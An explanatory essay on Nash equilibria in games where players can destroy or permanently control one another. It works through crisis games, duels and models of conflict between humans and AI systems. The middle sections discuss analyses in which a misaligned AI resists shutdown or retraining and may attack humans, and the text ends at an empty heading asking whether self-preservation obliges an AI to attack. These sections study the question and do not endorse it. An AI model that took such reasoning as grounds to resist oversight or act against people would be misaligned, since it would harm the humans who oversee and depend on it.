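# Nash equilibrium when players can eliminate one another

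## What a Nash equilibrium is, and what changes when players can be eliminated

Game theory studies decisions by parties who know that their actions affect one another. In *The Rules of the Game*, Rasmusen (2005) gives the example of oil-exporting countries that set their output while guessing at each other's output. An electric company that forecasts demand and decides whether to order a power plant is not in a game, because no other decision maker is reasoning about what it will do.

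A Nash equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash defined it in 1950 as a graduate student at Princeton. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, recount that the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had a comparable definition mainly for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash did not restrict the number of players or their payoffs, and economists, biologists and political scientists have since applied the concept to auctions, evolution and arms races. It also applies when players can destroy one another or take permanent control of one another, but in those games it often doesn't determine whether anyone will attack.

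### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies.

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player does in every situation that could arise, including those the player never expects to reach. Rasmusen uses the Rhineland, the border region that Germany remilitarised in 1936, to show how a strategy differs from an action. France's strategy was not to fight, and France did not fight. If its strategy had been to fight in response to remilitarisation, then on Rasmusen's account Germany would have stayed out, and France would again not have fought. France takes the same action in both cases, but only the first leads to the Second World War.

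A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, taking into account everything the player cares about. That can include money, territory and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, feeling guilty. If a general would rather lose a province than massacre a city, the payoffs already reflect that preference. Payoffs can't be compared between players, so a payoff of −5 for each of two states does not mean that they suffer equally.

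In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a small crisis between two states, here called A and B. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to escalate or submit. If neither escalates, the status quo continues. If only one escalates, the other capitulates. If both escalate, there is war. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B escalates | B submits |
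|---|---|---|
| A escalates | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| A submits | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others do. If B escalates, A's best response is to submit, since −1 beats −5. If B submits, A's best response is to escalate, since 1 beats 0. The same holds for B. To find the equilibria, go through the cells and ask whether either state would want to move out of each one alone:

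- Both escalate. Either state could submit and get −1 instead of −5, so this is not an equilibrium.
- Both submit. Either state could escalate and get 1 instead of 0, so this is not one either.
- A escalates and B submits. A would drop from 1 to 0 by submitting, and B would drop from −1 to −5 by escalating. Neither wants to move, and this is an equilibrium.
- A submits and B escalates. The same reasoning applies with the names exchanged, so this is an equilibrium too.

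A cell is an equilibrium only if no player would gain by changing strategy alone, so finding one player who would gain is enough to rule it out. Slantchev finds it disturbing that the status quo does not survive in either of these equilibria, even though both states rank it second among the four outcomes.

Neither state here has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is a best response whatever the others do. Each would have one if it lost only half a unit in a war, which would make the top left cell −0.5, −0.5. Escalation would then be the better reply to both escalation and submission, so both states would escalate and end up with less than the 0 they could have had. This version of the game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field.

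So far each state has chosen one course of action with certainty, which is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies. Some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The loser would always gain by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

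The crisis game has a mixed equilibrium in addition to its two pure ones. Let q be the probability that B escalates. A then expects −5q + (1 − q), or 1 − 6q, from escalating and −q from submitting. The two are equal when q = 1/5, so at that value A is indifferent between them and can randomise too. If A also escalates with probability 1/5, B is indifferent as well. War then breaks out one time in 25, and each state expects −0.2, which is worse for both than the status quo. This calculation needs more than a ranking of the outcomes, because the result depends on how much worse war is than capitulation.

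### Nash's definition and his theorem

In symbols, let s be a profile, meaning a list of strategies, pure or mixed, with one for each player. Let pᵢ(s) be the payoff of player i from that profile, and let (s; rᵢ) be the profile that results when player i alone switches to rᵢ. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative rᵢ,

pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ).

Each player's strategy is thus a best response to all the others. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in it is the best available against the other profile. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. To check for one, we only need to test switches to pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. For the same reason, a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies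 that do equally well, which is why we could find the value 1/5 above by setting two payoffs equal.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that "every finite game has an equilibrium point," where a finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. Given any profile, Nash calculates how much more each pure strategy would earn a player than the player earns now. He adds weight to the strategies that would earn more, then rescales so that each player's probabilities again sum to 1. The adjusted profile varies continuously with the original, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result from topology, implies that the adjustment leaves at least one profile unchanged.

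That profile must be an equilibrium. Each player is using at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the player's current average, and that strategy receives no extra weight. If any other strategy received extra weight, the rescaling would reduce the first strategy's share and change the profile. The profile does not change, so no strategy would earn the player more than the current average.

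The restriction to finite games matters because a game with infinitely many moves may have no equilibrium. For example, if two people each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because whoever is not winning could always have named a higher number. A game in which each player has finitely many moves, including attack, always has at least one equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium does not promise

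A strategy profile is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating alone; nothing more is required. Holt and Roth describe an announcement test, in which all the players announce their strategies at once and nobody wants to reconsider. They also read an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which each player has reason to keep as long as the others do, without a court or police to enforce it. This is the natural reading for states and any other players with no authority above them.

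A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by switching strategy alone. Nash's theory supposes that each participant acts independently, without coalitions, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if everyone would gain by moving together. In one example from the 1951 article, two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if both choose a, and both get 0 otherwise. If both choose b, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, although Nash labelled it an instance of instability.

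A game may also have several equilibria. Nash pointed out in the 1950 note that each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, but that this need not hold in other games. It does not hold in the crisis game, where A gets 1 in one equilibrium and −1 in another. Slantchev comments that the choice between them depends on what each player believes the other will do. Rasmusen calls a model with several equilibria underspecified because it does not yet give a full prediction, and says the modeller can either admit this or change the description of the game.

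Players don't always reach an equilibrium, even if there is only one. Holt and Roth report that behaviour quickly converges on the equilibrium in many experimental games, but that in many others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor. People often don't play the equilibrium the first time they meet a game, but get closer to it with practice. Many military conflicts happen only once in their exact form, so the players have no record to learn from. They have to work out what the other side is thinking, and what it thinks they are thinking, and Holt and Roth expect such reasoning to be imprecise.

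### Attack, hold and elimination

The loser of the crisis game gives way and gets −1, but it survives. Suppose instead that each player can either attack, which means trying to destroy the other player or take permanent control of it, or hold, which means not trying. Each player then has four possible payoffs, shown here for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other attacks | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
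| Player attacks | M | W |
| Player holds | S | P |

W is the payoff from attacking alone, P from peace, M from mutual attack, and S from holding while the other attacks. The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and chicken differ only in how the players rank these four payoffs.

W and S are averages over winning and losing, less the cost of the fighting, not the payoffs from certain victory and certain death. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), an economists' survey of formal models, treats war as a costly lottery that is always decisive, ends the game and gives the winner the whole of the disputed resource. A lone attacker has better odds in this lottery but can still lose. If players also care about what happens after they are gone, such as the fate of a population or a cause, S includes that too.

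Permanent control counts as elimination, as destruction does, because a rival that can never again act on its own has no moves left. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in a law review article on conflict between humans and AI systems, therefore treat "permanently disempower or destroy" as a single option open to each side. The victim may care a great deal which of the two happens, in which case its S will differ between them, but the attacker is rid of an opponent either way.

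A successful attack is irreversible, whereas a state that backed down in one crisis can stand firm in the next, and a firm that set its price too low can raise it. One common defence of Nash equilibrium, which Holt and Roth include among its interpretations, is that players adjust by trial and error until nobody can improve. But players who can eliminate one another may not survive long enough to adjust. A player that holds today can still attack tomorrow if it survives, but it cannot return to peace with a rival it has destroyed.

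Elimination also removes the player who would have punished the attack. When a game repeats indefinitely, the prospect of retaliation can make restraint an equilibrium, because a player who cheats gains once and is punished in later rounds. If the attack succeeds completely, the victim cannot retaliate, so any punishment has to come from forces that survive the attack or from a third party.

The survivor also controls what is left, for as long as it lasts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that this can make war attractive to players who understand their situation perfectly. A settlement divides what there is today and is better in the short run, but war offers a chance of permanent advantage. If doing better than the opponent today means doing better tomorrow too, the rewards compound.

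How much the survivor gains depends on whether anyone takes the loser's place. *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989) models two firms that can drive each other out of business, in a market where a new entrant immediately replaces any ruined firm. Ruining the rival may then not be attractive, because the new entrant may be a more difficult rival. Wars between states seldom destroy one side completely, and a defeated state that rebuilds in effect replaces itself. Elimination in the strict sense is therefore a limiting case that real attacks approach to varying degrees.

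### What a prediction needs as input

An analyst has to specify who the players are before using the definition of equilibrium to predict whether anyone will attack. Baliga and Sjöström treat each side as a single actor, which is a simplification for any government whose ministers and generals disagree. A third state that could attack a weakened winner is also a player, and leaving it out overstates W.

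The analyst also has to specify what the players can do and in what order. If A moves first in the crisis game and B sees the move before replying, B will submit once A has escalated, because it prefers −1 to −5. If A foresees this, it escalates and wins, so it is no longer uncertain which state will give way, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

The payoffs represent what the players want, and Rasmusen warns that working them out is often the hardest part of modelling a real situation. A small error in the payoffs can also do the most damage. Reducing the loss from war from 5 to one half turned the crisis game into a prisoner's dilemma. What the players know is separate from their payoffs. A government may be unsure how much its rival would suffer in a war, or whether an attack is already under way, and its best response can depend on the answer.

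When a game has several equilibria, the analyst also needs to know which one the players expect. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people coordinate on focal points, using clues such as shared past experience or the names of the options to pick out one equilibrium. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, little systematic work exists on what makes a strategy focal, because this varies with the players' culture and background, and mainstream game theory never built the idea into its formal structure. The analyst therefore has to look at the history of the particular players.

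## Which payoffs make attack an equilibrium

Mutual attack is an equilibrium if, for both players, the payoff when both attack (M) is at least as high as the payoff from holding while the other attacks (S). Peace is an equilibrium if, for both players, the payoff when both hold (P) is at least as high as the payoff from attacking alone (W). A game can meet both conditions, only one, or neither.

### The same moves under different payoffs

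Suppose that two players each hold half of a resource worth 1, and that a player's payoff is the amount it expects to end up with. If nobody attacks, each keeps its half, so P = 1/2. War destroys a share d of the resource and leaves 1 − d for the winner and nothing for the loser. A player who attacks while the other holds wins with probability f, so

W = f(1 − d) and S = (1 − f)(1 − d).

If both attack, each wins half the time, and M = (1 − d)/2.

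In the table below, f is always 0.8 and only the destructiveness of war changes. In the last two rows, a mutual war can destroy more than a one-sided one.

| Game | Share destroyed (one-sided, mutual) | W | P | M | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Both attack |
| Assurance game | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Both hold; both attack; each attacks with probability 0.4 |
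| Chicken | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | Either one attacks and the other holds; each attacks with probability 0.56 |
| Holding is dominant | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Both hold |

When war destroys a fifth of the resource, attack is dominant. A player gets 0.64 by attacking and 0.50 by holding if the other holds, and 0.40 by attacking and 0.16 by holding if the other attacks. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. Each player gets 0.40, but would get 0.50 if both held. Promising to hold doesn't help, because a player who believed the promise would still do better to attack.

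If war destroys half of the resource, a lone attacker expects only 0.40, less than the 0.50 it already has, so peace is now an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a player who expects an attack gets 0.25 by attacking and only 0.10 by holding. This is the assurance game, in which each player would hold if it could be sure the other would. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* includes a simple version, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

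The assurance game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other player attacks with probability q, the expected payoff is 0.25q + 0.40(1 − q) from attacking and 0.10q + 0.50(1 − q) from holding. These are equal at q = 0.4. When both players attack with that probability, each has an expected payoff of 0.34, and at least one of them attacks 64% of the time. Which of the three equilibria the players reach depends on how much each fears the other.

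The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when W falls to P, which happens at d = 1 − 1/(2f). For f = 0.8, that threshold is 0.375. A war that destroys 37% of the resource leaves a lone attacker with 0.504, just above P = 0.5, and one that destroys 38% leaves it with 0.496. Near the threshold, the prediction therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in damage, and no government can forecast a war's damage that precisely. Even if a lone attacker were certain to win (f = 1), attacking a player who holds would leave the attacker worse off than holding once war destroyed more than half of what the two sides have.

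Chicken arises when mutual war is much worse than a one-sided attack, for instance because both sides fire everything they have. In this example, mutual war destroys 90% of the resource. A player who expects an attack does better to hold, with a one-in-five chance of winning and keeping most of the resource, than to join a war that leaves almost nothing. Attacking is still the better response to a player who holds, so peace is not an equilibrium. With f = 0.8 and a one-sided war that destroys 20%, the game becomes chicken only if mutual war destroys more than 68%. Slantchev's crisis game has the same ranking of payoffs.

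Chicken has two pure equilibria, and in each of them one player attacks and gets 0.64 while the other holds and gets 0.16. In the mixed equilibrium, attacking and holding must again bring the same payoff:

0.05q + 0.64(1 − q) = 0.16q + 0.50(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.56. Both players attack in 31% of plays, neither attacks in 19%, and each player's expected payoff is about 0.31. So the prospect of a ruinous mutual war keeps the peace only if attacking alone is also unprofitable, as in the last row of the table.

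Mutual attack can be the only equilibrium even when just one of the two players would gain by breaking the peace. Suppose war destroys 30% of the resource, and that A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks alone, but B only with probability 0.6. A gets 0.56 from attacking alone, and attack is its dominant strategy. B would get only 0.42 from attacking alone, so it prefers peace. But B can work out that A will attack, and B's best response is to attack too, which gives it 0.35 instead of 0.14.

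The numbers also depend on the assumption that half of the resource is worth half as much as all of it. A player who mainly wants to survive would value half almost as highly as the whole. If such a player valued half at 0.9 and the whole at 1, an attack with a 0.8 chance of success would be worth at most 0.8, so the player would prefer peace even if war destroyed nothing.

### The balance of offence and defence

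The probability f measures how much military technology and geography favour the attacker. When one-sided and mutual wars are equally destructive, M − S = (f − 1/2)(1 − d), which is positive whenever f is above one half and something survives the war. More destructive weapons can add a peaceful equilibrium, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium as long as the attacker has the advantage.

Stronger defences can remove the attack equilibrium. With f = 0.4 and d = 0.2, a lone attacker expects 0.32 and its victim 0.48. Each player does better by holding, whatever the other does, so peace is the only equilibrium. War is no more destructive than in the prisoner's dilemma, so lowering f from 0.8 to 0.4 is enough to replace mutual attack with peace.

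Players act on their beliefs about f, so those beliefs matter as much as its true value. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that rational actors prefer to attack when conditions seem to favour it and nobody can tell offensive positions from defensive ones. Salib and Goldstein rely on this argument in their model of conflict between humans and AI systems.

### Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AI systems

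In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as smart as humans and can carry out long-term plans on its own. They expect such systems to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals that people do not want. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's. The system has an incentive to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down.

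An attack by humans in this model includes shutdown, retraining and total control. An attack by the AI system is any strategy that could stop humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, with the humans' first:

| | AI attacks | AI holds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans hold | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A player who attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Dividing each payoff by 6,000, the total in peace, puts the game in the terms of the running example. A lone attacker is certain to win, a one-sided war destroys a sixth of the total value, and a mutual war destroys two thirds.

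Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker can use the resources that the other side would have consumed.
- Attacks are costly, because they use up resources, cause collateral damage and expose the attacker to a counterattack.
- Offence has the advantage, so attacking is better than having to defend.
- Mutual attack consumes more resources than a one-sided attack.

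These four assumptions are reasonable, but they do not imply a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a lone attack, after its costs, leave the attacker better off than peace would, and none of the assumptions guarantees this. For example, all four could hold in a war that destroyed half of everything, and the game could still be an assurance game.

Salib and Goldstein write that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a lone attack were worth less than 3,000 to whichever side made it, peace would become an equilibrium and the game would be an assurance game. If the victim of a lone attack got more than 1,000 instead of 0, or if mutual war left both sides with less than 0, the game would be chicken.

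The article acknowledges that the situation could be modeled as an assurance game or as chicken. It uses the prisoner's dilemma because that game applies to many situations without a higher authority and is the hardest of the three to escape. This is a sensible way to test a proposal, since a remedy that works in the hardest case may well work in easier ones. It is much weaker evidence that humans and AI systems will actually face these payoffs. The article also points to classic models of great-power conflict with a similar structure, though whether the Cold War was a prisoner's dilemma is disputed.

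The model applies only to AI systems of moderate power. People can switch off a system too weak to resist. A strong enough system may do better in a mutual war than in peace, and then peace is not better for both sides. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to Salib that a side that knew it could win would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib agreed. In the running example, with a fifth of the resource lost, a player prefers mutual war to peace if its chance of winning is above 62.5%.

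### Can legal rights change the payoffs?

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still exploit the system, but if it obeyed, it would get 1,500 and the humans' payoff would fall from 5,000 to 3,500. Exploitation and obedience would form an equilibrium, because the system would get only 1,000 from fighting and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone.

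This solution is fragile. The transfer must give the AI system more than 1,000, or it will fight, and must leave humans with more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if a lone attack is worth 5,000 to humans. If it is worth only 3,999, no transfer meets both, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AI systems would trust the promise, because humans lose whatever the AI systems gain from it and could later take it back.

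They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrongfully harm them. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could still enforce an ordinary commercial contract, such as one in which humans sell computing power to an AI system in return for a vaccine, if either side failed to deliver.

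In the model, each side gets 3 from an exchange that both honour. Without courts, a buyer who took the goods without paying would get 5. A lawsuit reduces that to 2, so the buyer does better by paying. Property rights let the AI system keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who would rather damage or rob it than trade with it.

A successful lone attack yields 5,000 but ends the relationship, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges at 3 each, a trader has earned 5,001, more than the attacker. The prospect of future trade can deter attack only if nobody knows in advance which exchange will be the last. If both sides knew, neither would have any future trade to lose in that exchange, so each would do better by attacking. Each would foresee this in the exchange before and attack then instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, back to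 the first.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value that players place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just require more exchanges, but with these numbers it can also make trade insufficient however long it lasts. If each exchange is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, this limit is about 20% a year, and it has to cover both discounting and the risk that trade will break down for other reasons. Larger gains from each exchange would raise the limit.

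In Salib and Goldstein's model, legal rights can make peace possible but do not rule out war. If trade is valuable enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people and between states. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict between states found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. These findings support the general mechanism, but most of these people and states could not expect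 to eliminate their trading partners and keep everything.

### What if one side no longer needs the other?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, objects that trade protects humans only while they have leverage, either because the AI system depends on what they supply or because they could inflict losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. If humans would lose a great deal in a conflict, they might accept a peaceful bargain that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

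In Mohseni's model, an AI system that keeps all resources and works without humans produces a fraction θ of what it could produce with their help. If it gives humans a share x and receives their help, it keeps 1 − x at full productivity. A system that does not care about humans will therefore give them x only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive when humans use them, so that humans need one fifth of the resources to live as well as before. Humans can get that share through trade only if the system would be less than 80% as productive without them.

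Once the AI system is fully independent (θ = 1), humans can secure their fifth only if they can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable, but this is an assumption of the model, not a result.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade fails as a safeguard against an AI system that needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them. They think such a system may be far off, because even a system better than humans at everything gains by leaving some work to them. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it can save them for its most valuable tasks and pay humans to maintain the servers. If energy is the scarcest resource, the argument fails, since humans need energy to live. The dispute thus depends partly on which resource will limit AI systems, which is a question outside game theory.

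Salib and Goldstein also propose ways for humans to keep the ability to harm AI systems. One is an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. Another is a global off switch, which they think would help even if it worked only some of the time. With their payoffs, if the switch stopped more than 40% of an AI system's attacks on peaceful humans, and the AI system got zero each time, its expected payoff from attacking would fall below the 3,000 from peace. But humans would still get 5,000 by attacking an AI system that did not attack them, so the switch alone would not make peace an equilibrium.

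### Root's model of the United States and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China to develop AGI, in which each can cooperate or sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the single-round version is a prisoner's dilemma, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Sabotage can set a rival back without eliminating it, so it counts as attack in the strict sense only if the setback is permanent.

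Root then extends the model in several steps. The first three add "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the running example, a wonder weapon that makes its owner more likely to win raises f, which increases W and reduces S. Attacking becomes more attractive, and holding while the other side attacks becomes more dangerous.

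Repetition can instead make peace an equilibrium, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, where every peaceful round adds to both sides' wealth. But mutual sabotage in every round is also an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a longer future raises the value of the compounding advantage that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe. Repeated play therefore favors peace only if the players expect to gain more from future cooperation than from a lasting advantage.

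The last extension adds risks that both states share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. Root finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. In the running example's prisoner's dilemma, a lone attacker gets 0.64 and peace gives each player 0.50. If any attack also carries a risk above about 22% of a catastrophe that leaves both players with nothing, a lone attacker expects less than 0.50, and peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because the risk reduces M and S in equal proportion, so a player who expects an attack still does better to attack.

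## Duels between players who want only to survive

In the running example, the winner of a war takes the loser's resources. Suppose instead that neither player wants anything the other has, so the only benefit of destroying a rival is that it can no longer attack. Peace and a fight to the death are both equilibria between two such players, and a slight risk of unprovoked attack can make fighting the better choice.

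### A duel without spoils

*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) models two players who stand still and face each other with guns. In each round, both decide simultaneously whether to shoot (attack) or not (hold). A shot by player 1 kills player 2 with probability p₁, and a shot by player 2 kills player 1 with probability p₂. Both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. The duel continues until at least one player dies, which may never happen.

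Each player gets one unit of payoff for every round it is alive and nothing for killing the other. A unit received t rounds from now is worth γᵗ today, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A player that lives for ever therefore gets a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying all payoffs by 1 − γ makes living for ever worth 1.

A player with a stationary strategy shoots with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened before. Let a be the probability that player 1 shoots and hits in a given round, which is its probability of shooting times p₁, and let b be the same for player 2. While both are alive, player 1's expected payoff V satisfies

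V = 1 + γa(1 − b)/(1 − γ) + γ(1 − a)(1 − b)V.

The 1 is the payoff for the current round. The middle term covers the case in which player 1 kills its rival, survives and lives on in safety. The last term covers the case in which nobody dies and the players face the same situation again. If player 1 dies it gets nothing more, so that case adds no term. Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

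v = 1 − γb / [1 − γ(1 − a)(1 − b)].

The fraction is what player 1 loses because its rival may kill it. If b is zero, the fraction is zero, and player 1 gets 1 whatever it does. If b is positive, raising a increases the denominator and reduces the loss, so player 1 does best to shoot in every round. A more complicated plan does no better against a stationary rival, because player 1 faces the same problem in each round.

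There are thus two stationary equilibria, one in which neither player ever shoots and one in which both always shoot. In both, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In every other pair of stationary strategies, at least one player doesn't shoot in every round even though its rival sometimes shoots, and that player would gain by shooting more.

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are as follows.

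| | Other always shoots | Other never shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Player always shoots | 0.42 | 1 |
| Player never shoots | 0.18 | 1 |

If both players keep shooting, each is the only survivor a third of the time, and both die a third of the time. Both would do much better if neither shot, but mutual shooting is still an equilibrium, because a player who stops while the other keeps shooting sees their payoff fall from 0.42 to 0.18.

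In this duel, the payoff from attacking alone (W) equals the payoff from peace (P). In the running example, the two were equal at only one level of destruction, on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Players who want only to survive are always on that boundary, however well they shoot.

### Weak dominance and small mistakes

Peace between these players depends on indifference, because a player whose rival never shoots does equally well by shooting or holding fire. If the rival instead shoots with probability 0.01 in each round, perhaps by accident, always shooting gives the player a payoff of 0.992, compared with 0.957 for never shooting.

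One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Among stationary strategies, always shooting weakly dominates all the others. Because the dominance is only weak, peace can still be an equilibrium, unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if each player is certain that the other will never shoot.

Nash's definition allows players to use weakly dominated strategies. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). He supposed that players sometimes use a strategy they did not intend, as if their hands had trembled. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of such mistakes, every player's strategy remains a best response as the mistakes become rarer and rarer. An equilibrium of a finite two-player game passes this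 test exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated.

Suppose each duellist chooses once, at the start, between always shooting and never shooting. If a rival who means to hold shoots by mistake with probability ε, shooting gives a payoff of 1 − 0.58ε and holding gives 1 − 0.82ε. Shooting is better for every ε above zero, so the equilibrium in which neither shoots is not robust to small mistakes. The equilibrium in which both shoot is robust, because shooting remains the best response to a rival who occasionally holds by mistake.

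The test rules out peace only because these players care about nothing except survival, so it doesn't show that survivors will shoot each other. The advantage of shooting is only 0.24ε, and when mistakes are rare, almost any drawback the model leaves out would outweigh it. Even against a rival who shoots in 1% of rounds, a player gains only 0.035 by shooting, so it would do better to hold fire if shooting also meant losing 0.04 through guilt or lost trade.

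### Retaliation after a miss

Stationary strategies don't depend on past play, so they rule out retaliation. Suppose instead that each player holds until somebody shoots, and from then on shoots in every round. If both follow this plan, nobody ever shoots. A player who shoots first kills its rival with probability p₁ and is then safe. With probability 1 − p₁ it misses, and both players shoot from the next round on.

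The loss from mutual shooting is γp₂/[1 − γ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]. To find the cost of breaking the peace, multiply this by the probability of a miss and, since the fight starts one round later, by γ once more:

γ²p₂(1 − p₁) / [1 − γ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Kehagias prints γ³ in place of γ² because that calculation includes an extra peaceful round between the miss and the reply. Breaking the peace lowers a player's payoff either way, so peace is an equilibrium for every discount factor. The published version, *On the Nash equilibria of a simple discounted duel* (Kehagias, 2024), adds that the threat is credible, since a player who has been shot at does best to shoot back.

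In this duel, the threat of retaliation deters a player from shooting first only to the extent that the first shot may miss. With hit probabilities of one half and γ = 0.9, breaking the peace lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0.74. If both players hit 99% of the time, it lowers the payoff by only 0.008.

Peace kept by the threat of retaliation can survive some mistakes. Suppose that a rival has a 1% chance of firing unprovoked in each peaceful round, and that any shot starts a fight to the death. When both players hit half the time, holding fire yields 0.93 and shooting first yields 0.74. When both hit 99% of the time, holding fire yields 0.92 and shooting first yields 0.98. Holding fire is better as long as the chance of unprovoked fire per round is below about 6% in the less accurate duel, or about 0.1% in the more accurate one.

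Patience lowers the limit too. In the less accurate duel, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it from 6% to about 0.7%. A patient player cares more about a danger that will still be there in a hundred rounds, and killing the rival is the only way to end that danger in this model. Patience usually favours cooperation in repeated games, though, because a patient player also cares more about future punishment.

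Retaliation also supports some stranger equilibria. Kehagias shows that if γ is close enough to 1, the players can fire at each other for a fixed number of rounds and then stop for good. With γ = 0.9 and suitable hit probabilities between 6% and 10%, they can fire at regular intervals and hold fire in between. They can't hold fire until a known later round and then begin to shoot, because each would gain by firing one round early, while the other was still holding. Trading partners who know which exchange will be their last face the same problem.

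### When killing also brings a gain

Most real attackers gain something besides safety. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs* (Kehagias, 2023), each player gains G for killing the other, loses L for dying, and gets nothing if both live forever, with no discounting. Shooting at a peaceful rival now earns G, so peace is not an equilibrium in stationary strategies. The only stationary equilibrium is for both players to always shoot.

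Retaliation can still keep the peace if dying is bad enough compared with how good killing is. For player 1 the condition is

L/G > p₁[1 + p₂(1 − p₁)] / [p₂(1 − p₁)],

and player 2 must meet the same condition with p₁ and p₂ exchanged. If both hit half the time, death has to be more than 2.5 times as bad as killing is good. At 90% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 10.9, and at 99% it has to exceed 101. The same condition applies if the players use tit-for-tat, in which each copies what the other did in the previous round.

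### Does self-preservation oblige an AI to attack?

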